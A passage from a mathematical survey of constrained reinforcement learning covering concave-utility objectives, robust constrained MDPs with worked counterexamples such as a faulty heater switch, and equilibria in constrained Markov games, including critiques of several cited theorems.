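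Strict concavity of $F$ can also help, because it makes the optimal occupancy measure the only maximiser of the Lagrangian at $\lambda^*$. Suppose the earlier example, with the demonstrator who plays fast 40% of the time, also has a cost budget of 0.25. The best policy then plays fast with probability 0.25, the multiplier is 0.6, and $p=0.25$ is the only maximiser of $-2(p-0.4)^2+0.6(0.25-p)$. In the linear problem, every policy maximised the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier. However, the penalised problem is no longer an ordinary MDP, because the value of a visit depends on how often the agent makes it.

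### A reward that changes every round

Fenchel duality turns the problem back into ordinary MDPs. A concave function is the minimum of its tangent planes:

$$F(\mu)=\min_w\big[w\cdot\mu+h(w)\big],\qquad h(w)=\max_x\big[F(x)-w\cdot x\big].$$

The vector $w$ has one entry per state-action pair, and $w\cdot\mu$ is the value of a policy in an ordinary MDP with reward $w(s,a)$. Maximising $F$ is therefore a game in which one player chooses a policy and the other chooses the reward. Each round of Zahavy and colleagues' algorithm has two steps:

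1. The reward player chooses $w_k$. One good choice is the gradient of $F$ at the average $\bar\mu$ of all the occupancy measures so far.
2. The policy player solves the MDP with reward $w_k$, or takes a single learning step on it.

After $K$ rounds, the algorithm returns the mixture of all the policies.

In the imitation example, the reward from the gradient is $2(0.4-\bar p)$ for fast and the negative of this for slow, where $\bar p$ is the share of fast so far. The agent therefore plays fast when $\bar p$ is below 0.4 and slow when it is above. If it starts with fast, its first five actions are fast, slow, slow, fast, slow, and $\bar p$ is then exactly 0.4.

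The proof is short if the policy player solves each MDP exactly. Its policy does at least as well under $w_k$ as the optimal $\mu^*$, so

$$w_k\cdot\mu_k+h(w_k)\ \ge\ w_k\cdot\mu^*+h(w_k)\ \ge\ F(\mu^*).$$

If the reward player has average regret $\delta_K$, the average of the left-hand side over $K$ rounds is at most $\min_w[w\cdot\bar\mu+h(w)]+\delta_K=F(\bar\mu)+\delta_K$. Hence $F(\bar\mu)\ge F(\mu^*)-\delta_K$. Standard online learning algorithms achieve $\delta_K$ of order $1/\sqrt K$. If the policy player uses a learning algorithm instead of computing an exact best response, its average regret adds to the error.

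The analysis assumes bounded rewards. Entropy violates this assumption because the reward for a state includes $-\log\bar\mu(s)$, which grows without limit as the agent's share of time in that state goes to zero. Adding a small constant inside the logarithm keeps the reward bounded.

When the transitions are unknown, Zahavy and colleagues calculate that the policy player needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples if it takes one learning step per round, and $1/\varepsilon^3$ if it solves each MDP from scratch. Both figures assume that the reward player learns each policy's visit frequencies without using any samples. Estimating these frequencies from new runs in every round raises the first figure to $1/\varepsilon^3$, though Zahavy and colleagues conjecture that reusing old data would avoid this.

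Policy gradients also work with nonlinear objectives, even though $F$ need not be concave in the policy's parameters. *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2020) shows that the gradient solves a saddle-point problem and that the agent can estimate it from its own runs. Because $F$ is concave in the occupancy measure, gradient ascent converges to the global optimum, with an error of order $1/t$ after $t$ iterations. The error shrinks exponentially if $F$ is strongly concave. Zahavy and colleagues object that the guarantee requires solving a new saddle-point problem exactly at every step, while the practical algorithm solves it only approximately.

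### Steering towards a convex set

Miryoosefi and colleagues start from the constraints instead of the objective. At each step the agent observes a vector $z$ of measurements, such as distance travelled and whether it hit a rock, and the expected discounted sum of these vectors, $\bar z$, must lie in a convex set $C$. In 1956, David Blackwell studied a similar question, called approachability, for repeated games with vector payoffs.

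If $C$ is a cone, the distance from $\bar z$ to $C$ is the maximum of $u\cdot\bar z$ over vectors $u$ of length at most 1 that satisfy $u\cdot x\le 0$ for every $x$ in $C$. The maximizing $u$ points from $C$ towards $\bar z$. An online learner updates $u$, and the policy player solves an ordinary MDP with reward $-u\cdot z$, which pushes $\bar z$ back towards $C$. Adding a constant measurement turns other bounded convex sets into cones with little loss of accuracy.

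After $T$ rounds, the distance of the mixture policy from $C$ exceeds the smallest possible distance by at most

$$\Big(\frac{B}{1-\gamma}+\epsilon_1\Big)\frac{1}{\sqrt T}+\epsilon_0+2\epsilon_1,$$

where $B$ bounds the length of $z$, and $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ are the errors in solving each MDP and in estimating its measurements. With $B=1$, $\gamma=0.99$ and no such errors, reaching a distance of 5, where totals can be as large as 100, takes 400 rounds, each with a full reinforcement learning problem. The bound doesn't contain the Slater margin, because $u$ never grows beyond length 1. However, the method only finds a feasible policy. To maximise reward, the operator has to add a minimum reward to the constraints and search for the highest minimum that is still attainable.

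In a gridworld test, the agent had to keep its discounted probability of hitting a rock below 0.2. The method needed about 8,000 samples to satisfy the constraints, and its reward was similar to that of a Lagrangian method. It could also enforce the diversity constraint, which the Lagrangian method could not handle.

### Learning with curved objectives and constraints

Brantley, Dudík and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings*, allow the objective to be a concave function of the expected total reward and the constraint to be a convex function of $m$ expected total costs. This setting covers diminishing returns, for example, but not entropy, which depends on the whole occupancy measure.

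The usual bonus does not work here, because a higher reward or a lower cost is no longer always better. Instead, the agent searches the confidence intervals for the rewards and costs that make the objective highest and the constraint easiest to satisfy. This search is still a convex programme. If the objective and constraint functions both have Lipschitz constant $L$, regret after $K$ episodes is of order $LH^{2.5}S\sqrt{AK}$, and constraint violation is at most $m$ times that.

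Both measures apply the curved function to the average over episodes, so errors in different episodes can cancel as they do in net violation.

Brantley and colleagues also study knapsack constraints, where total consumption over all $K$ episodes must stay within a budget $B$ with high probability. The agent may skip an episode, earning and consuming nothing. Let $R$ be the regret bound for ordinary expected-cost budgets, of order $H^{2.5}S\sqrt{AK}$. The agent plans each episode for a budget of $(B-R)/K$ instead of $B/K$. Skipping leaves the whole per-episode budget as margin, so the tightening argument of section three gives a total loss of order $HKR/B$. This grows more slowly than $K$ whenever $B$ grows faster than $\sqrt K$.

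The theorem requires $B>R$. With 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, $R$ is about $14{,}000\sqrt K$ even without constants and logarithms. An agent cannot consume more than $10K$, so before about two million episodes the theorem covers only budgets too large to constrain it.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) combine the Lagrangian with Fenchel duality in *Double Duality* to handle constraints on the whole occupancy measure. The product of a multiplier and the slopes of a tangent plane is not jointly concave, so they treat the product as a single variable, as Zahavy and colleagues had proposed without analysing the regret. In each round, the policy player again faces an ordinary MDP whose reward combines the slopes for the objective and the constraint.

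Their algorithm handles large state spaces if $F$ and $G$ depend on $\mu$ only through the average of a known feature vector of length at most $B_\psi$. One of their two settings is a control problem where the next state is an unknown linear function of $d_\phi$ known features plus Gaussian noise. Regret is then of order

$$\Gamma B_\psi\sqrt{HK}+B_\psi Hd_\phi\sqrt K,$$

where $\Gamma$ bounds the multiplier and grows as the Slater margin shrinks. Net violation has only the second term. The other setting is a linear MDP whose features the agent must learn, and the $\sqrt K$ rate holds there too. This matches the $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples that Zahavy and colleagues conjectured, but Li and colleagues assume an oracle that jointly finds the best policy and the most favourable model in the confidence set. That problem is NP-hard in general.

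Tightening the constraints removes the violation here as well. Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal (2021), in *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Constraint Violations*, prove zero violation and an average regret of order $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps, if the problem has a solution in the interior of the feasible set. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also aims for zero violation, but with several objectives at once.

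### One run is not the average run

All these guarantees apply $F$ and $G$ to the expected occupancy measure. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, object that an operator who deploys a policy once cares about the visit frequencies $\hat\mu$ of that one run. For linear functions the distinction disappears on average, since $\mathbb E[r\cdot\hat\mu]=r\cdot\mathbb E[\hat\mu]$, so ordinary CMDPs are unaffected. For a concave $F$, Jensen's inequality gives only

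$$\mathbb E[F(\hat\mu)]\le F(\mathbb E[\hat\mu]).$$

In the one-step imitation example, a policy that plays fast with probability 0.4 matches the demonstrator exactly on average. In a single run, however, the agent plays either fast, at a squared distance of 0.72 from the demonstrator, or slow, at 0.32, for an expected squared distance of 0.48. Always playing slow gives 0.32 in every run, so it is the better policy for one deployment. If a constraint limited the squared distance to 0.05, the mixed policy's average behavior would satisfy it, but every individual run would violate it.

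For squared distance, the gap equals the summed variance of the visit frequencies divided by $n$, the number of runs the operator averages over, which gives $0.48/n$ here. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024) prove in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* that the gap is at least $c/(2n)$ times this summed variance whenever $-F$ is strongly convex with constant $c$.

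In the other direction, Mutti and colleagues compare the best policy for $n$ runs with the best policy for the expected measure. If $F$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, the loss from using the wrong one is at most

$$4LH\sqrt{\frac{2S\log(4H/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The loss can never exceed $2L$, because two distributions differ by at most 2 in total absolute difference. With 20 states, 10 steps and $\delta=0.05$, the bound falls below $2L$ only after about 107,000 runs, so it gives no information about a single deployment. Their small experiments do. In an exploration task with three states and six steps, the best single-run policy visited all states equally often in every run, while the policy that was optimal for the expected measure sometimes failed to.

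The size of the gap depends on how the policy randomises. The table compares three policies for an agent that repeatedly chooses between fast and slow. Each policy plays fast half the time on average, so the entropy of its expected action frequencies is $\log 2\approx0.69$.

| Policy | Average entropy of a run, 2 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate between fast and slow | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Toss a coin at every step | 0.35 | 0.69 |
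| Toss a coin once and stay with the result | 0 | 0 |

The policy in the last row is a mixture policy, the kind most algorithms in this section return. Extracting a stationary policy from the averaged occupancy measure, as in section three, would instead give the policy with a coin toss at every step.

The gap can persist in long runs, even for stationary policies. Santos and colleagues give a discounted counterexample to the suggestion by Mutti and colleagues that the gap fades in infinite-horizon problems. The agent moves from the start state to one of two states and stays there forever. If it chooses each with probability 1/2 and the objective is $-\sum_s\mu(s)^2$, the gap is $\gamma^2/2$, or 0.49 for $\gamma=0.99$. With average reward and a unichain process, the gap vanishes for a stationary policy because the visit frequencies of every run converge to the same limits.

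To optimise for a single run, the agent has to remember what it has already done. Mutti and colleagues add the whole history to the state, which gives an ordinary MDP whose size grows exponentially with the horizon. Since $F$ depends only on visit counts, storing the counts would be enough. A ten-step episode with three states has 59,049 possible sequences of states but only 66 possible sets of counts, though the number of possible sets still grows quickly with the number of states. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) avoids solving the enlarged problem in full by planning during the run with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible continuations from the current history. This method outperformed the baselines in the paper's experiments.

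## Constraints under model uncertainty

The guarantees so far apply to the process that the agent planned for or learned from. A policy that meets its budget in a simulator may exceed it in the real environment if the transition probabilities differ. A robust CMDP therefore replaces the single transition model with a set $\mathcal P$ of models, and asks for the best worst-case reward among policies whose worst-case cost stays within the budget:

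$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}V_r^{\pi,P}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{P\in\mathcal P}V_c^{\pi,P}\le b .$$

An imagined opponent, again called Nature, picks the model from an uncertainty set after seeing the policy. The set describes how far the simulator may be from reality. Unlike the confidence sets of section six, it doesn't shrink as the agent collects more simulated data.

### Rectangular uncertainty sets

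An $(s,a)$-rectangular set lets Nature choose the next-state distribution separately for every state-action pair. A common choice is a ball around the simulator's distribution $P^0$, such as the total variation ball

$$\mathcal P_{s,a}=\Big\{P:\ \tfrac12\sum_{s'}\big|P(s')-P^0(s'\mid s,a)\big|\le\sigma\Big\}.$$

Here Nature can move up to $\sigma$ of probability from the best next states to the worst. If the simulator leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.8 and to a state worth 0 otherwise, then with $\sigma=0.1$ Nature can lower the expected value from 8 to 7. A Kullback–Leibler ball instead limits $\sum_{s'}P(s')\log(P(s')/P^0(s'))$, so Nature cannot give positive probability to next states that are impossible in the simulator.

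Without a budget, rectangular sets keep planning easy. The agent works backwards as usual, but values each action by its reward plus the lowest expected value of the next state over $\mathcal P_{s,a}$. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction, explains that a single worst-case value function is then lowest in every state at once, whereas for general sets even evaluating one policy's worst case can be NP-hard. However, rectangular sets are pessimistic. For example, if exactly one of two bridges is closed, a rectangular set that allows for either closure also allows for both.

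### Two worst models at once

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, constructed a two-state example in which strong duality fails. We can picture it as a heater with a faulty switch. Each step with the heater on earns 1 and costs 1. In each of these steps the agent either leaves the heater alone or presses the switch, which turns it off with a probability $q$ between 0.25 and 0.75. After one step off, the heater comes back on by itself. It starts on, and the discount factor is 1/2. (Ma and colleagues require a minimum amount of time off, which is the same constraint.)

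If the agent presses the switch with probability $x$, the heater is on for an expected discounted total of $4/(2+qx)$ steps. For a known $q$, reward and cost are therefore equal. For an unknown $q$, the reward is lowest when the switch works well ($q=0.75$) and the cost is highest when it works badly ($q=0.25$):

$$\min_P V_r=\frac{16}{8+3x},\qquad \max_P V_c=\frac{16}{8+x}.$$

This difference undermines the usual argument at several points. With a known model, the Lagrangian is the value of the single reward $r-\lambda c$. Here it combines a reward value from one model with a cost value from another, so it is no longer the robust value of any single reward. For $\lambda=27/11$, and leaving out the constant $\lambda b$, the Lagrangian is about $-2.91$ for both always and never pressing the switch. Solving the robust MDP with reward $r-\lambda c$ instead forces Nature to use one model for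 both reward and cost. This raises the value of always pressing to $-2.59$, so the solver would wrongly prefer it.

Dynamic programming fails for a related reason. Nature ranks the next states by their reward value in one term and by their cost value in the other, so the best action depends on two value functions. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* that no general Bellman-type recursion can both converge to the Lagrangian value of every policy and let the agent choose the best action in each state greedily.

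Averaging occupancy measures, the main step in section two's proof, no longer works either. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin at the start and then either always presses the switch or never does. This mixture has the same value as the stationary policy with $x=8/17\approx0.47$ when $q=0.25$, and the one with $x=8/19\approx0.42$ when $q=0.75$, so no stationary policy matches it under both models.

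### The size of the gap

With a budget of $17/9\approx1.889$, halfway between the worst-case costs of always and never pressing, a stationary policy needs $x\ge8/17$ and has a worst-case reward of at most 1.7. The dual value, at $\lambda=27/11$, is $19/11\approx1.727$, leaving a duality gap of $3/110\approx0.027$. More generally, for budgets $b$ between $16/9$ and 2, the best worst-case reward of a stationary policy is $b/(3-b)$. This function is strictly convex, but the proof of strong duality needs a concave one.

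Ma and colleagues report a much larger gap of $21/22$ for a requirement equivalent to a budget of 1. That problem has no feasible policy, because every policy has a worst-case cost of at least $16/9$. The reported gap also puts the dual value below the optimum, which is impossible. Their formulas are correct for feasible budgets, so the counterexample still holds, but with the smaller gap.

### One coin toss at the start

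According to Ma and colleagues, an earlier primal-dual method by Wang, Miao and Zou (2022) assumes strong duality. Zhang and colleagues prove strong duality under Slater's condition. This appears to contradict the heater example, but they allow a different class of policies. Their agent draws one deterministic policy from a mixture for each episode, while Ma and colleagues consider stationary policies that randomise at every step.

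In the heater example, tossing a fair coin at the start gives a cost of exactly $17/9$ and a reward of $19/11$ in the worst case, which is the dual value. The agent could get the same result by remembering its first action and repeating it whenever the heater is on. Both memory and an initial draw improve on a stationary policy here, although neither does when the model is known.

The two papers also differ in when Nature moves. Zhang and colleagues define the worst-case value of a mixture as the average of its components' worst-case values, so Nature picks the model after the draw. If Nature had to commit before the draw, the mixture would do at least as well. For example, if exactly one of the two bridges is closed and an agent picks a bridge by coin toss, it gets across half the time when Nature chooses which bridge to close before the toss, and never when Nature chooses after seeing the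 result. In the heater example the order makes no difference, because the value of never pressing doesn't depend on $q$.

Under Slater's condition, strong duality holds for mixtures of finitely many policies whether Nature moves before or after a policy is drawn from the mixture. If Nature moves after the draw, reward and cost are linear in the mixture weights. If Nature moves first, the worst-case reward is a minimum of linear functions, and therefore concave, and the worst-case cost is convex.

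Even with a zero duality gap, the agent must maximise the Lagrangian for a given $\lambda$, and the greedy recursion fails to do this. Zhang and colleagues solve the problem for a special case. At each step, with probability $\beta$, Nature can send the process to any state, including a fail state that earns nothing, violates the constraints and cannot be left. The fail state is the worst outcome for both reward and constraints, so the same model is worst for both. The problem becomes an ordinary CMDP with discount factor $\gamma(1-\beta)$.

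In *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) show that such special structure is probably necessary in general. They prove that finding a nearly optimal stationary policy for a robust CMDP is NP-hard even with rectangular sets, and that deciding whether a feasible one exists is also NP-hard. The hard problems have many constraints, so the result does not rule out an efficient method for problems with a single constraint.

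### Remembering the remaining budget

In *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP*, Ganguly and Ghosh (2025) give the agent memory by adding the remaining budget to the state, as section eight did for anytime constraints. Their motivating example is a variant of that section's two-step episode, with the same budget of 1. Chance still picks fast or slow with equal probability in the first round, and the agent picks in the second, but fast now earns 1 and costs 1 in either round, while slow earns and costs nothing. An agent that remembers the first round can choose the opposite in the second, so that total reward and cost are both 1 in every run.

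If Nature can shift the first-round probability by up to $\delta$, an agent without memory can play fast with probability at most $1/2-\delta$, because the first round may cost $1/2+\delta$. Its worst-case reward is $1-2\delta$, or 0.8 for $\delta=0.1$. The loss disappears as $\delta$ goes to zero.

Their algorithm, robust constrained value iteration (RCVI), uses a generative model of the simulator:

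1. Estimate the simulator's transition probabilities from $N$ samples per state-action pair, as in section four.
2. Working backwards, compute each action's worst-case reward and cost for every combination of state and remaining budget.
3. In each combination, choose the action probabilities that maximise reward while the expected remaining cost fits the remaining budget, with a small allowance for estimation error. If no action fits, maximise reward alone.

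For relaxed feasibility with total variation balls, Ganguly and Ghosh prove a bound of order

$$\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The bound for balls in chi-squared distance is larger by a factor of $1+\sigma$. The sample count is given as $NSA$, but the algorithm draws new samples at each of the $H$ steps, which adds another factor of $H$. For Kullback–Leibler balls, the bound grows as $H^4/(\varepsilon^2\sigma^2p_{\min}^2)$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive transition probability in the simulator. The theorem multiplies this expression by $S^2A^2$, but the discussion after it multiplies by $SA$. Setting $\sigma=0.1$ and $p_{\min}=0.01$ makes the bound a million times larger than it would be without these two terms. Computation is polynomial for one budget but grows exponentially with the number of budgets.

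The third step is stricter than the original constraint, because the remaining cost has to fit the remaining budget in every state instead of on average over runs. Ganguly and Ghosh argue that the agent rarely reaches a state where no action fits, but this cannot be true in general. Suppose the budget in their example is lowered to 0.6, with $\delta=0.1$. Always playing slow is feasible, since the first round costs at most 0.6 on average. But if chance plays fast in the first round, the budget is already gone, so the algorithm as written maximises reward and plays fast again. If chance plays slow, the algorithm plays fast with probability about 0.6. The expected cost is about 1.3 even if Nature shifts nothing, which is more than twice the budget. The theorem therefore seems to need a further assumption, such as that some action always fits the remaining budget.

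### Switching between reward and cost

Ma and colleagues avoid multipliers by adapting CRPO, the switching method from section three. Their algorithm, rectified robust policy optimisation (RRPO), works with worst-case values and, like CRPO, takes a natural policy gradient step to reduce any cost that exceeds its budget by more than a tolerance. When the costs are acceptable, RRPO differs from CRPO by comparing the policy's worst-case reward with a target. If the reward is more than the tolerance below the target, RRPO takes a step to raise it. Otherwise it stores the policy and sets the target to that policy's reward.

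RRPO returns the last policy it stored, whereas CRPO draws one at random. In a test on the simulated robot HalfCheetah, RRPO's output varied much less than CRPO's.

After $T$ iterations, the expected reward gap and the constraint violation are both of order $1/\sqrt T+\Delta_{\mathcal P}$, where $\Delta_{\mathcal P}$ is the diameter of the uncertainty set, the largest total variation distance between two of its models at any state-action pair. Reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ on top of the $\Delta_{\mathcal P}$ term takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ iterations. Each iteration takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples to evaluate the policy, so the total is about $1/\varepsilon^4$ samples. The theorem also assumes that every policy visits every state with at least some fixed probability under its worst model.

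No amount of data removes the $\Delta_{\mathcal P}$ term. An earlier version of the paper omitted it because of an error in the proof, which Ma and colleagues corrected after discussion during peer review. The term weakens the result considerably because, as they acknowledge, an algorithm that ignores the uncertainty should satisfy a bound of the same kind. The theorem therefore doesn't show that RRPO is safer than ordinary CRPO, and the evidence for that comes from experiments.

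### Searching for the highest attainable reward

*Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) first shows that policy gradients can fail on the Lagrangian even at the optimal multiplier. In its example with two models, the gradients for reward and cost come from different models and cancel in the relevant components. The policy then stalls at a local optimum whose penalised value is at least $3\gamma H/16$ worse than the best, or about 1.7 for $\gamma=0.9$.

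Their alternative is the epigraph form, which replaces the sum of reward and cost by a maximum. For a target reward $y$, define

$$D_y(\pi)=\max\Big\{y-\min_P V_r^{\pi,P},\ \ \max_P V_c^{\pi,P}-b\Big\}.$$

A policy reaches the target within the budget exactly when $D_y(\pi)\le0$. The algorithm has two loops:

1. For a fixed $y$, minimise $D_y$ by policy gradients, using at each step only the gradient of the larger term.
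2. If the minimum is at most zero, raise $y$, and otherwise lower it. Halve the search interval each time until it is short enough.

In the heater example with a budget of $17/9$, a target of 1.70 passes at $x=8/17$. A target of 1.72 fails because reaching it requires $x\le0.434$, while staying within budget requires $x\ge0.471$. The search finds the true optimum for stationary policies, unaffected by the duality gap.

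Kitamura and colleagues claimed that this takes about $1/\varepsilon^4$ evaluations of worst-case values, but they have since withdrawn the result in an erratum. The proof relied on policy gradients always finding the minimum of $D_y$, and in 2026 they showed that this fails even for a robust MDP without constraints. Their counterexample has three states and two possible models. One policy has a worst-case cost of 0.505 and another has 0.1, but every small change to the worse policy raises the cost under at least one of the models. Gradient descent with small steps never escapes the worse policy if it starts there.

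The 2026 paper also gives conditions under which descent succeeds, such as a unique worst transition model for each policy. A robust CMDP can violate this condition at its solution. At the target of 1.70 in the heater example, both terms of $D_y$ are zero, and their worst models have $q=0.75$ and $q=0.25$, so the worst model is not unique. The bisection remains correct if the inner loop solves its problem exactly, but if it stalls, the bisection may reject a target that some policy could reach.

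### What robust feasibility costs in reward

The experiments give mostly a rough picture of the trade-off between robustness and reward. In Ma and colleagues' gridworld, the short route to the goal passes obstacles that are dangerous when the ground is slippery. RRPO learned a longer route, while CRPO took the short one. Each ordinary step reduces the reward by 0.1, so the detour lowers the total reward whenever the ground isn't slippery. In HalfCheetah, the robust method without a constraint scored highest but exceeded the energy budget, while RRPO earned more than a primal-dual method within the budget. Ganguly and Ghosh's test on a simulated river compared three robust methods, which all reached the same worst-case reward, so it doesn't show how much reward a robust method gives up.

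Robustness can also increase reward when conditions change. Zhang and colleagues trained a simulated racing car with discount factors of 0.95, 0.925 and 0.90; the lower two correspond to $\beta$ of about 2.6% and 5.3%. They then altered the car's power, inertia, brakes and steering. The policies trained with lower discount factors satisfied more of the constraints, and they also earned more reward under some changes to the steering.

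In the heater example, suppose the switch actually works half the time. An agent that knew this would press it with probability $4/17$ and earn 1.889, which equals the budget. The robust policy presses it twice as often and earns 1.789. If $q$ were 0.25 instead, the agent that had planned for 0.5 would exceed the budget by 0.054. Protecting against that violation therefore lowers the reward by about 0.10, or 5%, when the simulator is right.

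## Constrained Markov games

Nature, the opponent in a robust CMDP, has no budget of its own. In a constrained Markov game the other decision-makers have both aims and budgets. $M$ agents observe the same state, each picks an action, and the joint action determines the next state. Agent $i$ has its own reward $r_i$, cost $c_i$ and budget $b_i$. Writing $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of all the other agents, agent $i$ faces the problem

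$$\max_{\pi_i}V_{r_i}^{(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})}\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_{c_i}^{(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})}\le b_i .$$

If the other agents keep their policies fixed, they are part of the environment, and the remaining agent faces an ordinary CMDP. In a constrained Markov game, however, all the agents choose their policies at the same time.

### Own and coupled constraints

Chen, Ma and Zhou (2022), in *Finding Correlated Equilibrium of Constrained Markov Game*, mention a radio jammer with a limit on its average power, and users of a shared channel with limits on their latency. The users' constraints are coupled because each user's latency depends on how much the others transmit, whereas the jammer chooses how much power it uses. In a Markov game, however, even a power limit can be coupled, because other agents may push the jammer into states where it needs more power.

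Coupled constraints can be private or common. Under a private constraint, only agent $i$ has to respect $b_i$, and the other agents may ignore how their actions affect its ability to do so. Under a common constraint, all agents must respect a shared budget.

### Nash and correlated equilibrium

A constrained Nash equilibrium is a set of independent policies that meets every budget and in which no agent can raise its reward by changing only its own policy while staying within its budget. The policies an agent can switch to therefore depend on the other agents' policies. Suppose playing fast costs an agent 1 only when the other agent also plays fast, and the budget is 0.25. The agent may always play fast if the other never does, but at most half the time if the other plays fast half the time.

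Definitions of equilibrium differ on whether a deviation must also satisfy the other agents' constraints. *Stationary Markov Nash equilibria for nonzero-sum constrained ARAT Markov games* (2021) requires a deviation to satisfy only the deviating agent's own constraint, as we do here. Chen and colleagues' definition requires it to satisfy every agent's constraint, but the gap that their algorithm reduces is defined using only the deviating agent's own constraint.

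In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint action and tells each agent its own part, and no agent gains by replacing the recommended action with another. Chen and colleagues prove that checking only deterministic replacements, which is enough without budgets, is not enough with them. In the fast/slow example, viewed as a game with one agent, "always slow" passes the deterministic test because always switching to fast exceeds the budget. But switching a quarter of the time stays within the budget and gains 0.15.

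Budgets also change the set of equilibria. Boufous, El-Azouzi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Correlated Equilibria*, show that some constrained equilibria are not correlated equilibria of the game without constraints, since a budget can rule out a deviation that would otherwise be profitable. According to *Constrained Phi-Equilibria* (2023), the set can also be non-convex. For example, suppose agent 1 chooses between fast and slow, with rewards 1 and 0.4 and a budget of 0.25 on its expected cost. Slow costs nothing, and fast costs 1 if agent 2 plays A and nothing if agent 2 plays B. Agent 2 is indifferent between A and B. In one equilibrium, agent 2 plays A and agent 1 plays fast a quarter of the time. In another, agent 2 plays B and agent 1 always plays fast. If a mediator picks between these equilibria with a fair coin, agent 1's expected cost is only 0.125. Agent 1 can then gain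 0.075 without exceeding its budget by switching to fast in a third of the cases where the mediator recommends slow, so the mixture is not an equilibrium.

### When an equilibrium exists

Altman and Shwartz proved in 2000 that a constrained Nash equilibrium in stationary policies exists under a strong form of Slater's condition. Whatever stationary policies the other agents choose, each agent must have a policy that stays strictly under its own budget. In Singh and Hemachandra's (2012) restatement, the theorem also requires irreducibility for average-cost games, meaning that the process can get from any state to any other under all stationary policies.

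The condition is demanding. A jammer can always satisfy it by switching off, but a user of a crowded channel may be unable to keep its latency down if everyone else transmits constantly.

*Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games* (2023) uses a fixed-point argument over occupancy measures. For finite games it runs as follows:

1. Take one occupancy measure per agent and extract a stationary policy from each, as in section two.
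2. For each agent, hold the others' policies fixed and find all the occupancy measures that solve its CMDP. They are the solutions of a linear program, so they form a convex set, which is not empty because the agent can meet its budget.
3. Apply Kakutani's theorem. It says that a map from a compact convex set to its non-empty convex subsets has a point that belongs to its own image, provided that the limit of best responses is always a best response to the limit.
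4. At such a point every agent's policy solves its CMDP against the others, which is an equilibrium.

(Step 1 is continuous only if the agents visit every state. Irreducibility ensures this for average costs, and in discounted games one can start in every state with a small probability and let that probability go to zero.)

Step 3 needs the strong Slater condition. Suppose a policy meets the budget against the other agents' limiting policies. Mixing in a little of a strictly safe policy keeps it within budget against nearby policies too, so the agent's best reward cannot jump at the limit.

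Without the condition, an equilibrium may not exist. Suppose two agents each choose once between fast and slow. Agent 1 earns 1 for fast and 0 for slow, incurs a cost of 1 if both play fast, and has a budget of 0. Agent 2 has no cost constraint. It earns 0.5 for slow, 1 for fast if agent 1 also plays fast, and 0 for fast otherwise. If agent 2 never plays fast, agent 1 always does, so agent 2 does better by playing fast. If agent 2 plays fast with any positive probability, agent 1 must always play slow, so agent 2 does better by playing slow. Agent 1 can always meet its budget by playing slow, but its cost can never be below the budget.

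With a budget of $\nu>0$, there is an equilibrium in which agent 1 plays fast with probability $1/2$ and agent 2 with probability $2\nu$. As $\nu$ shrinks, agent 2's probability goes to zero. Once it is zero, agent 1 can play fast all the time, so the limit is not an equilibrium.

The game has no correlated equilibrium either, so a mediator does not help. If the constraint is common, meaning agent 2 also has to avoid the cost, then "agent 1 fast, agent 2 slow" is an equilibrium. *On characterization and existence of constrained correlated equilibria in Markov games* (2025) finds the same difference in general: the strong condition is necessary for private coupled constraints, while a weaker one is sufficient for common constraints.

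### A primal-dual method for correlated equilibrium

Chen and colleagues fix a joint policy and ask how much one agent could gain by replacing its recommended actions while staying within its budget. Under a strong Slater condition for such replacements, this problem has no duality gap. The proof uses probabilities of whole episodes instead of occupancy measures, because the policies may depend on the history.

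Their algorithm gives each agent its own multipliers. In every round the agents compute an approximate correlated equilibrium of the unconstrained game with rewards $r_i-\lambda_ic_i$, and each agent then raises or lowers its multipliers according to its own overspending. After $T$ rounds the algorithm returns the joint policy of one round, drawn at random. For the inner game Chen and colleagues use V-learning, a decentralised method in which each agent keeps a value for each state and treats its choice of action as a bandit problem. The total is of order

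$$\frac{H^9SA^2}{\varepsilon^4}$$

samples, where $A$ is the largest number of actions of any single agent. Ten agents with five actions each have nearly ten million joint actions, and the bound does not grow with that number. The agents do need a common source of random numbers to carry out the joint policy.

The theorem bounds the expected positive violation of the returned policy by order $1/\sqrt T$ plus the error of the inner solution. This cannot be right as stated, because with one agent the algorithm is the basic loop of section three. In the fast/slow example, that loop's expected positive violation stays near 0.19 however long it runs, and only its net violation vanishes. Keeping the draw secret and treating the result as a mixture doesn't repair the claim, since a mixture of equilibria need not be an equilibrium.

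### Why a repair is unlikely

Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* that finding even one constrained correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete when costs depend on everyone's actions. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but no known efficient algorithm, and its best-known member is finding a Nash equilibrium. One-step games are Markov games, so the result applies to constrained Markov games.

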